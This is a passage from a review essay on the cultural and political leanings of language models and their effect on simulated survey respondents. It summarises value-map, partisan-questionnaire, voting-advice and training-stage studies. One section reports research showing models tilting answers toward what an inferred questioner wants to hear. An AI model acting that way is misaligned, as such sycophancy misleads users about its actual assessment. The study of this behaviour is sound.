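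The ratings have problems too. The two models' ratings correlated only moderately (r = 0.58), and both models had access to each user's country and may share the bias they were meant to detect. The woman in the dilemma has also said that she wants to keep her job, so advice to keep it may reflect the assistant's tendency to support what users want as much as a view about marriage.

The audit is more useful for comparing versions of the same prompt, which were written in English or the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". When the country was named, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice did not change significantly. The shifts are small on a scale of 1 to 5 and go in opposite directions, so writing in a user's language does not reliably bring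 out the values of that user's country.

Naming the country in an English prompt had a larger effect, making the advice 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations more collectivist, depending on the model. But this comparison uses only ten answers per model to prompts that named no country, and for Claude the margin of error includes zero.

### Whether the questionnaire produces the lean

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map exercise with 12 models, including four from Chinese developers and AceGPT, which had extra training on Arabic text. All ten models that they could place, including the four Chinese ones, were on the self-expression side of the map. They could not place AceGPT, which refused to answer the question about national pride, or a small Llama model, which refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion.

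Nguyen and Ahmad argue that if Western training text caused the lean, models built for other populations should answer more like those populations. The Chinese models did not, so Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the clustering less to the training data than to the questionnaire, ten questions in English with the answers reduced to two dimensions. Their conclusion does not quite follow, because Chinese developers may also train on a great deal of English text or on the output of American models. But the questionnaire is a serious alternative explanation, since most of the early evidence came from similar questions in English.

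Their evidence about noise is stronger. They asked each question in 30 versions, using ten descriptions of the respondent, each in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone, and separately repeated one version with different random seeds. They divided the variation within each model by the variation between models. For 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the ratio was above 1, so the noise was larger than the differences they wanted to measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. A change of tone alone moved a Mistral model by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as GPT-4o was from the average country in the study by Tao and colleagues.

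The models cluster only loosely. All ten score above zero on the self-expression axis, but their scores range from 0.88 to 6.05. On the secular axis, they range from −1.72 to 3.96. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini are about three units apart.

However, the noise ratio compares noise with the spread between models, not between countries. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, the spread would be tiny and the ratio high, even if that answer was far from what people in most countries think. A high ratio is therefore a good reason not to rank models by how Western they are, but only a weak reason to doubt that they lean the same way.

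### Other questions and other languages

If the rival explanation is right, the lean should shrink or disappear when researchers use other questions or another language. Haslett and colleagues changed both. They gave ten American and ten Chinese models a 36-statement moral questionnaire and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. The models answered in English and in Chinese, with an American persona, a Chinese one or none. The team compared each model's pattern of ratings with those of thousands of Chinese and American respondents, after adjusting for any general tendency to rate high or low.

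All 20 models were closer to the American respondents than to the Chinese ones on both questionnaires. Similarity can be at most 1, for identical patterns. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than to Chinese respondents, and this difference was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Matching the language to the respondents raised similarity by 0.04, and matching the persona raised it by about as much. So neither English wording nor the map can be the main cause of the lean.

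The choice of questions matters more. On the moral questionnaire, the difference came mainly from statements about caring for people who suffer, which Americans and the models rated much higher than Chinese respondents did. On the other questionnaire, it came largely from four questions, where the models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming benefits illegally. A survey without such questions might show a much smaller lean.

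On the moral questionnaire, Chinese people's average answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. Some of the models' resemblance to Americans may therefore come from how much answers vary within each country, though every model's answers tilted toward Americans substantially more than the Chinese average did.

Other multilingual studies have mostly had similar results. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral judgements with survey data and found that the judgements varied with the language but still matched data from WEIRD countries best. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), switching between English and Chinese made no significant difference on most of the cultural dimensions tested.

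Where language matters, its effect depends on the topic. *Clash of Languages* (2026) covered 16 languages and 14 political topics and found that no language had a fixed lean. Two languages that produced very different answers on one topic could produce similar or reversed ones on another. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared DeepSeek with four Western models and found the largest difference on Mandarin questions about institutions, in scenarios involving corruption or governance. Testing only in English would not have shown this difference, which is probably due to political moderation of Chinese-language content.

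Models' answers resemble Western values on average, but this lean can be absent or reversed on a particular questionnaire or question. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which GPT-4's answers to one standard values questionnaire matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones. The model tested in *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) was closest to Russia and Vietnam, and furthest from the Netherlands, on whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours.

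### What "Western" covers

Durmus and colleagues define the West as Europe, the United States, Canada and Australasia, but the countries that models resemble do not fit this definition well. Uruguay, which the definition excludes, was one of the two countries closest to the model in *Which Humans?*. The definition also includes eastern Europe, where the values of many countries are far from those in the models' answers.

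*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the answers of newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. Each person's similarity score is 1 minus the average distance between their answers and the model's, measured as a fraction of the answer scale. Averaged over ten models, scores were highest for Swedes and lowest for Bulgarians, a difference of 0.09. Scores were also higher for people who were more educated, less worried about money or less religious. Protestants scored 0.05 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, the lowest-scoring religious groups.

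A country might score well simply because it has more graduates or fewer believers. Wightman and colleagues checked this by reweighting every country to the same mix of 15 characteristics, such as education, income and religion. The differences between countries hardly changed. So if simulated personas answer like Swedes by default, giving them Bulgaria's mix of ages, incomes and religions would probably not be enough to make them answer like Bulgarians.

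As with the distance scores, middling answers can raise these scores. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which had the highest overall scores, tended to choose the middle of the scale. The team found that people's tendency to give extreme answers did not explain the main results, but thought it could explain some of the pattern in those two models.

The phrase "American values" also overstates how closely the answers match the United States. Haslett and colleagues found that models are nearer to Americans than to Chinese people, but they compared only those two countries, so their result doesn't show that Americans are the best match in the world. Tao and colleagues listed the three countries nearest to each of four GPT models on the Inglehart-Welzel map. These were Finland, Andorra and the Netherlands for GPT-4o, and Sweden, Norway and Denmark for GPT-3.5. The United States was not among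 the nearest three for any of the four models. "Western" in these studies mostly means secular, individualist and tolerant about sex and family, and some Western countries fit that description much better than others.

### Differences the studies cannot resolve

These methods cannot determine which of several similar countries a model resembles most. GPT-4o's distances from Finland and the Netherlands differ by 0.25 units, about a tenth of the largest shift that a change of tone produced. The map's two axes also capture only 39 percent of the variation in answers to its ten questions, so a model can be at the same point on the map as a country and still disagree with its people on several questions.

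National averages also hide differences within a country. Libovický cautions that age and economic status may matter as well as nationality, and that claims about which countries a model represents need a more detailed method than comparing answer distributions. In the European data, country alone explained 7 to 28 percent of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. For most models, country explained much less when the questions were about abstract personal values instead of opinions on public issues.

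Large differences are safer to act on. Without a persona, simulated respondents will probably be too secular and too tolerant of homosexuality and abortion to represent people in Jordan or Ghana. But attitudes to homosexuality and corporal punishment also divide liberals from conservatives within a single country, as Haslett and colleagues point out. Comparing national averages therefore cannot show whether a model is answering like an American or like a liberal.

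## Where the answers fall between left and right

Surveys of a single country record each respondent's politics, so they can show whether a model's answers are closer to those of the general public or to those of liberals. In most such comparisons in the United States, models' default answers are to the left of the public's. How far left depends on the test, and models that write balanced essays often still choose left-leaning answers on a questionnaire.

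### Sixty groups of Americans

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Each of the 60 demographic groups in the study gave answers closer to those of the whole public than any model did.

OpenAI's assistants gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people than its base models did, but AI21's assistant stayed close to the base models. Post-training with human feedback therefore doesn't always move answers to the left.

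Text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's assistants, typically gave a single option a probability above 99 percent, so nearly uniform guessing cannot explain its answers. Its approval of Joe Biden was also above 99 percent. The model resembled liberals and moderates when the team exaggerated each group's real answers by concentrating them on the most popular option. A silicon sample from such a model would leave out not only Republicans but also Democrats who disapprove of Biden.

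All nine models poorly matched the views of Mormons and people who often attend religious services, as well as older and widowed people. Telling a model which group to imitate helped only a little. The team tested this on 22 groups and 500 contentious questions, identifying the group through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short self-description or an instruction to pretend to be a member. They then kept whichever version came closest to the group's real answers, which a researcher without those answers could not do. Even so, most models improved by a similar amount for every group, and none of the gaps between groups closed.

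The lean also varied by topic. On religion, two OpenAI assistants that were liberal overall were closest to conservatives.

### Newer models and the person who seems to be asking

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (April 2026), Törnberg and Schimmel put 1,540 of the same Pew questions to six newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57 to 63 percent of the questions. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, the figure was 75 to 82 percent.

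Törnberg and Schimmel then added one sentence before the question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." On the 500 most partisan questions, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77 percent to 14–43 percent. A matching sentence from a "progressive Democrat" raised the share by less, to 85–93 percent. The models also seemed to treat an unidentified questioner as left-leaning. When the researchers asked them what the questioner wanted to hear, without saying who that was, the models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75 percent of the time.

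On this evidence, tests of political bias partly measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. But a model could also treat the added sentence as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican, which would make the sentence a persona prompt. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift but doubt that it explains all of it, partly because the models furthest to the left by default moved right the most. That is weak evidence, since they tested only six models and any instruction that brought them all to a similar position would produce the same pattern.

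A few words about politics can reverse the lean. On the 30 most partisan questions, the conservative sentence moved answers away from the Democrats' by 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. Presenting the questioner as an "ordinary American answering a survey", with no mention of politics, moved them by only 0.035. A simulated public whose personas include no political views would therefore probably keep most of the lean.

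### Polarised and less polarised topics

The largest comparison across regions is Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, which covers 43 models from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East, released between April 2023 and September 2024. The team asked each question ten times and classed the answers on polarised topics, such as immigration and abortion, as pro-Democrat, pro-Republican or neutral. A model's score is

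> (Democratic answers − Republican answers) / all answers × (1 − entropy / log₂ 3)

Entropy measures how mixed the answers are. It is 0 when all the answers fall into one class and log₂ 3 (about 1.58) when they divide equally among the three classes. The score runs from −1 (always Republican) to +1 (always Democratic).

The second factor makes inconsistent models look neutral. Suppose a model gives six Democratic answers, two Republican ones and two neutral ones. The first factor is 0.4, but the entropy is 1.37, so the score is only 0.05. Democratic answers outnumber Republican ones three to one, yet the model appears almost unbiased. An evenly divided public would score 0, as would a model that always gave the neutral answer.

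Scores for the 41 models with enough valid answers ranged from −0.39 to 1.00 and averaged 0.23. Peng and colleagues classed 24 percent as left-leaning (above 0.4), 46 percent as centre-left (0 to 0.4) and 29 percent as centre-right (below 0). A model's region of origin was not significantly related to its political position. However, closed models, which include most of the widely used assistants, gave valid answers only 45 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for open ones.

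The models varied widely on the topics that the team considered less polarised. Their concern about climate change averaged 3.15 out of 5, but some scored as low as 1. Some centre-right models showed strong concern about discrimination, so a model's position on abortion or immigration does not predict its other answers well. The team's division of topics into more and less polarised is debatable, since Democrats and Republicans disagree strongly about climate change.

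### Questionnaires and voting advice

Voting-advice websites ask people whether they agree with policy statements and then match them with a party. Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The Political Ideology of Conversational AI*, gave ChatGPT the statements from German and Dutch voting-advice sites, along with the Political Compass Test. Its answers were left-libertarian and matched the Green parties best in both countries. Motoki and colleagues (2023) also found that ChatGPT's answers were closer to those of Democrats in the United States, Lula's supporters in Brazil and Labour supporters in Britain.

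A language model can agree with many left-wing policies without having a consistent left-wing worldview. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) used voting-advice questions from seven European countries and first checked whether a model's answers stayed the same when the questions were reworded. The larger models were closest to left-leaning parties overall. They supported the welfare state and environmental protection, but also the right's tougher law-and-order policies, and had no consistent position on migration or foreign policy.

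Tests before elections in 2026 gave mixed results. In Denmark, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested several popular models on questions from the 2022 general election and found them centrist or left of centre, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). In Sweden, a team gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 issues and compared the resulting 148,000 texts with the parties' positions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that only Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, stood out, on migration, crime and gender.

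The models' middle position on Swedish issues may partly reflect the writing tasks. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports support for two opposing proposals on a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for). The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the country's gender recognition law. They apparently tended to support whichever proposal the task mentioned, which would make a model look centrist if the list of proposals is balanced between left and right. Grok opposed a third legal gender (−0.46) and strongly supported repeal (+1.92).

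American results were far more partisan. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test by the research studio Convovo, which asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races, without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent. (OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.)

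Both models could search the web, and Grok's results often included conservative voter guides and posts on X. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases. The 92 percent may therefore reflect Grok's search results more than the model itself. Anyone building a silicon sample should switch off web search or treat it as part of what they are testing.

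### How the answers read to Americans

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the political slant of answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions. The respondents made about 180,000 paired comparisons (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the 30 questions, they saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

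Readers perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. They rated models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek as roughly neutral on average. In a later run that Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*, using models available by late summer 2025, all the major models except Gemini leaned noticeably left, Grok most of all.

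In June 2026, the Washington Post tested newer models with questions from the same study. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) limited each answer to 30 words and recorded whether it gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, published by The Decoder, lists the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments: 80 percent for GPT-5.5, 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 percent for Grok 4.3 and 7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab presents as a conservative model, reached 50 percent.

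A thirty-word answer has little room to present a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test and removed its restrictions one at a time. The first row below gives the Post's own figures.

| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post test | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
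| Without any of the Post's writing instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The fringe questions include one on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, an idea most Republicans would also oppose. With the fringe questions excluded, most answers covered both sides, but an answer can cover both sides and still favor one. Under a stricter scoring of the answers in the last row, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5 percent of Claude's showed at least some preference for the left. Other language models did this scoring, though the author checked samples by hand.

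### The developers' own tests and changes over time

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's charged language, presenting political opinions as the answering model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, OpenAI reports scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and scores about 30 percent lower for GPT-5. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones.

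OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias, but most conversations are not about politics.

Anthropic's test compares a model's replies to paired requests from opposite political sides. According to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, GPT-5 was even-handed in 89 percent of cases and Llama 4 in 66 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 percent of its replies and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28 percent. The result depends partly on the grader. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, when Claude was the grader, it marked some pairs as uneven because one reply had more depth or better evidence, even though both were helpful. Hall objects to companies using their own models as judges, and his team found that models' ratings of slant often differ from Americans' ratings.

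These tests suggest that written replies have become more balanced, but multiple-choice answers show no similar change. GPT-5 scored as clearly less biased than GPT-4o on OpenAI's test. But Törnberg and Schimmel found that both models held almost the same left-wing position on the Political Compass Test, between −1.10 and −1.18 on a scale from −2 to +2. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* likewise found that Grok was the only chatbot it tested that had changed much as politics in Washington shifted.

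Grok's position varies more from test to test than that of most models. In *New results of state-of-the-art LLMs*, Rozado found Grok-3 closer to the centre than its rivals on four political questionnaires. Readers, however, judged a Grok model the most left-leaning in 2025. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) also describes the evidence on Grok as mixed. DeepSeek's results vary too, since readers saw its models as neutral in 2025, but V4 Pro was second only to GPT-5.5 in the Post's test.

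Rankings also change with the length of the conversation. The evaluation firm Vetto used conversations of 26 to 30 messages in which a simulated user tested a model's neutrality. Grok 4.3 passed 72 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 34 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most balanced model in the Post's test, 30 percent. A ranking of models by political bias on one task therefore can't be relied on for another.

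### Economic and social questions

For economic simulations, answers about taxes, prices and public spending matter more than answers about abortion, but most studies combine them into one score. The study of 43 models has no separate measure of opinions on taxes or spending among its polarised topics. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring several dimensions separately. They found that closed models were markedly more progressive than open ones on cultural questions, but this is little evidence of the models' views on economics.

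The available evidence suggests that models also lean left on economic policy. ChatGPT favoured limits on rent increases in the study by Hartmann and colleagues, and the larger models in European testing supported the welfare state. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy and single-payer health care, in which the government pays for everyone's treatment. The New York Sun's *AI Chatbots by Google, OpenAI, Others Overwhelmingly Favor Left-Wing Political Perspectives* reports a study in which chatbots favoured regulation over libertarian positions. A reader commenting on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* says that models consistently score left on both the economic and social axes of the Political Compass, except for one Grok release.

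A tendency to agree with statements could distort such scores, but probably not enough to explain the economic result. Törnberg and Schimmel count 25 right-wing and 10 left-wing statements in the social part of the test, so a model that agreed with everything would score to the right there. The economic statements are almost evenly divided, with 11 right-wing and 10 left-wing by their count.

None of this measures economic behaviour, such as what households buy. The models' political lean is a more direct problem when researchers simulate how households would vote on a tax, or whether they trust the government to spend the money well.

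### Agreement with experts

Some answers may count as left-leaning because they follow the evidence. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* gives the example of tariffs. There is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, and most Republicans used to cite it, so reporting it is not necessarily partisan. The same could apply to climate change and vaccines. The essay also mentions an experiment by Fulay and colleagues (2024) in which models trained to score statements only for truthfulness tended to develop a modest left-wing lean.

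This is a good objection to calling every left-leaning answer a bias, but it does not explain all the evidence. Whether to keep the death penalty depends on conflicting values as well as facts, and so did many of the questions in the perceived-slant study. Democrats also saw a slant in most companies' models, so the result does not come only from Republicans rejecting facts they dislike.

For a simulation, it matters less why the model gives the answer. Suppose an economist wants to know how households would react to a new tariff. If many real households expect it to bring back factory jobs, the simulated households need to expect that too, even if most economists disagree. A model that gives every simulated household the expert view may predict real households' spending badly, even if it gives excellent advice.

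### Why a neutral assistant may simulate people badly

Asking models to be neutral makes their essays more balanced. Harrison reports that readers found such answers less biased and of higher quality, and trusted them more. They used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often and presented arguments from both sides.

A simulated population is balanced when its opinions divide in the same proportions as the public's. Suppose 60 percent of the public supports a tax and 40 percent opposes it. If a thousand simulated people each explain both sides, their answers don't provide an estimate of either figure. If they all choose a middle option, their answers show no disagreement. To match the public, about 600 of them would have to support the tax and 400 oppose it, with the same kinds of people on each side as in the public.

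Brookings found that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer questions on two political quizzes. If a researcher forces such assistants to choose, their answers may reveal a lean that their balanced essays conceal. Readers rated Google's models as the least slanted in 2025, but Gemini 2.5 Flash tied with DeepSeek-R1 for the most left-wing score on the Political Compass in Törnberg and Schimmel's test.

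## How training produces the lean, and which model to choose

A model could acquire a political lean from the text it first learns to predict, from the example replies it later learns to copy, or from the ratings that reward some replies over others. Experiments on open models suggest that all three contribute. Outsiders cannot run the same stage-by-stage tests on closed models such as ChatGPT or Claude because the developers do not release the intermediate versions.

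### The training text

In the best-known experiment, Feng, Park and colleagues (*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, 2023) gave two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, further training on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit. They then placed each model on the Political Compass, whose social and economic scales both run from −10 to 10. Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same direction as the text. The largest shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were far smaller, and neither more text nor longer training pushed the models to the extremes.

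Partisan text can therefore cause a lean, but that does not show that ordinary training text is partisan. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, using two language models to classify large samples of documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5 percent of the documents used to train the base models were political, and the left-leaning ones outnumbered the right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. In the example replies used to train OLMo 3, the ratio was 6.3 to 1. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifiers missed left-leaning pieces more often than right-leaning ones when tested on news articles that people had labelled.

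The team also compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues with the models' answers and found an average correlation of 0.88. The models mostly favoured a larger welfare state and opposed free-market economic policy. OLMo 3's base model already showed the same pattern of positions as its later versions, though more weakly.

A correlation over eight issues can't prove that the text caused the answers. The four collections of text used to train the base models also correlated at 0.96 with each other, so a model would probably match a collection it had never seen almost as well as its own. That similarity may be one reason models from different developers lean the same way.

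### Example replies and ratings

Post-training usually begins by training a model on example replies. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two popular sets of examples and tested them during training with 550 questions on topics such as immigration. GPT-4o classified each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The models' positions changed early in training, and the direction depended on the training examples. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised its share of neutral replies about immigration by 38 percentage points, and nearly all of the increase came in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, barely changed that share but raised support for immigration by 15 points. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat makes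 models neutral because the version of ChatGPT in those conversations tended to avoid taking sides. If so, training a model on replies from another company's chatbot can carry over that company's decisions about neutrality.

Next, developers usually train a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Bhatia and colleagues found that a standard set of such pairs changed the model's positions less, because both replies in a pair tended to take a similar stance. On climate change, however, the share of supportive replies rose by 20 points with one training method and 27 with another.

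Many developers use the ratings to train a reward model, a program that scores replies as the raters would, and then train the assistant to score highly. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three published reward models with 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

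To test whether the raters' politics explained the lean, the team trained new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, using everyday facts, science questions and claims about entities in Wikipedia. They removed the little political material they found, but the left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of 12 cases. Differences in writing style might explain this for one of the four sets of facts, but not for the others. On taxes, both kinds of reward model gave higher scores to the right-leaning statements, so an economist can't assume that the overall lean applies to every economic question. The models were small by today's standards, and GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements.

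None of these experiments separates the effect of the raters' own opinions from that of the written guidelines they were given on what makes a good reply. A developer might give a model a political position deliberately, or by accident while trying to make it polite and helpful.

### How training exaggerates a lean

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They then trained three base models on example answers, varying the share that came from one group from 0 to 100 percent.

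On questions that the training covered, the models exaggerated the imbalance in their training examples. If 70 percent of the examples gave the Democrats' answer, the model would typically agree with Democrats on more than 70 percent of those questions. The lean was weaker on other questions. Letting the model reason before answering kept its rate of agreement much closer to the share in the training examples.

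Further training did not always remove a lean. A second round of example replies, split about evenly between the groups, brought every model back to the middle, but evenly split preference pairs left the models close to where they had started. A developer may therefore fail to make a finished model neutral if earlier training gave it a strong lean.

Post-training also reduces the variety of a model's answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to produce answers in given proportions, such as A in 70 percent of replies and B in 30 percent. Across three model families, the average error (total variation distance) was about 0.2 for the base models and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the post-trained ones. In OLMo 2, the error grew at every stage of post-training.

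For a silicon sample, this loss of variety can matter more than the original lean, because it can turn a base model's slight preference for one answer into near-unanimity.

### The developer's country and the language of the prompt

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages, rather than answer opinion questions. Each model then rated how favourable its own description was. Western models were relatively positive about people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while Chinese models were relatively critical of people known for opposing China's government.

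The language of the prompt had a similar effect, even within one model. The contrast was sharpest between American models prompted in English and Chinese models prompted in Chinese. The American models were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians, and the Chinese models to Soviet and North Korean leaders. But models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said in an interview with Dolan (2026) for *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* that choosing a model means choosing an "ideological lens", though he added that the effects may be fairly small in isolation.

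The study did not identify the cause, and newer versions have since replaced the models it tested. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, looked for the cause by comparing base and post-trained versions of seven small open models. They gave the models stories about clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had no clear preference for or against China, but the post-trained version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1.

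In six of the seven model families, post-training moved the answers towards the developer's side, but with so few developers this could be chance (p = 0.125). Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, but when it had to explain its reasoning first, it chose China about half the time. The base models may have had preferences that a multiple-choice test did not reveal. Prompting in Chinese moved five of the seven assistants towards China, but on average the shift was not significantly larger than in their base versions, so part of the language effect probably comes from the original training text.

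A developer's country therefore seems to affect how a model judges governments and politicians. But a Chinese model does not necessarily answer like the Chinese public. On questions about divorce, homosexuality and welfare fraud, the Chinese models in the earlier comparison gave answers almost as close to Americans' answers as the American models did.

### Simulating Americans and Chinese people

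*Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a Chinese model is better at playing Chinese respondents. The researchers built personas from 2,457 Americans in a 2020 election survey and 2,000 people in a Chinese online survey, then asked the personas five questions from their own survey. Accuracy was the share of personas that gave the same answer as the real person.

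DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 performed about equally well on most topics, including immigration, gun control and the minimum wage. DeepSeek led by only one percentage point on foreign aid and individualism in China. The two large differences were on whether the law should permit abortion, where DeepSeek did best (53 percent), and on whether rich people deserve better medical care, where Qwen did best (54 percent, against 36 for DeepSeek).

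| Model | Abortion: Democrats | Abortion: Republicans | Medical care: low income | Medical care: high income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 40% | 14% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 33% | 53% | 55% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 60% | 12% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 | 59% | 33% | 11% | 27% |

On abortion, a model that simulated one party well simulated the other poorly. GPT-4o made its simulated Democrats too conservative, even though its default answers usually lean left. So a model's default lean does not reliably predict whether its answers will be too liberal or too conservative when it is given a persona.

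Qwen's success with low-income Chinese personas is misleading. It gave the same answer for 99.9 percent of them, and about 55 percent of the real people happened to give that answer too. Flattening of this kind can raise an accuracy score. The other three models did worse on this group than the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

The fifth model, DeepSeek-R1, gave invalid answers 57 percent of the time on average, and 99.6 percent of the time on abortion. It often ran out of space before it finished reasoning, and it sometimes replied to the Chinese questions by praising government policy instead of choosing an option. Writing the prompts in Chinese improved most models' accuracy on medical care but did not help consistently on other topics.

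Some of these results may be unreliable. The Chinese personas included only sex, age, education and income, while the American ones also included party, ideology, race and religion. More than 80 percent of the Chinese sample had a college degree, so the sample does not represent China's population. The breakdown by education also seems to contain an error, since DeepSeek's figures on medical care are identical to Llama's and inconsistent with DeepSeek's overall accuracy.

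### Base or post-trained

The main reason to choose a base model is that its answers are more varied. In the test by Jang and colleagues, base models came closer to the requested proportions, although they also failed when there were five unequal options. Some of that variety may be random, since older base models chose each answer to census questions almost equally often once researchers averaged over the order of the options.

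Base models probably follow personas less reliably, because post-training teaches models to follow instructions. The evidence here measures a simpler skill, answering in the required format, and not how well a base model would play a retired teacher or a small-business owner. In Bladon and Bent's test, Mistral's base model gave the two permitted letters a combined probability of 0.04 percent, and Ceron and colleagues got many invalid answers from Pythia.

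Post-trained models follow the format but often give the same answer repeatedly. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas and asked each persona the same OpinionQA question 50 times. In 57 percent of cases, all 50 answers were identical. The simulated public's answers had an error of 0.46, and giving the personas the traits of the actual respondents did not reduce it. Randomly changing the option order, the phrasing and the position of the persona in the prompt cut the error to 0.36. Asking GPT-4o directly for the percentages gave an error of 0.22.

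This again favours stated percentages for a population estimate. A post-trained model with varied prompts is more practical for simulated households, with a base model as a comparison where one is available. For current assistants, *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) tests how well 20 models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, keep to a persona in surveys, chats, websites and apps.

### Open or closed, one developer or several

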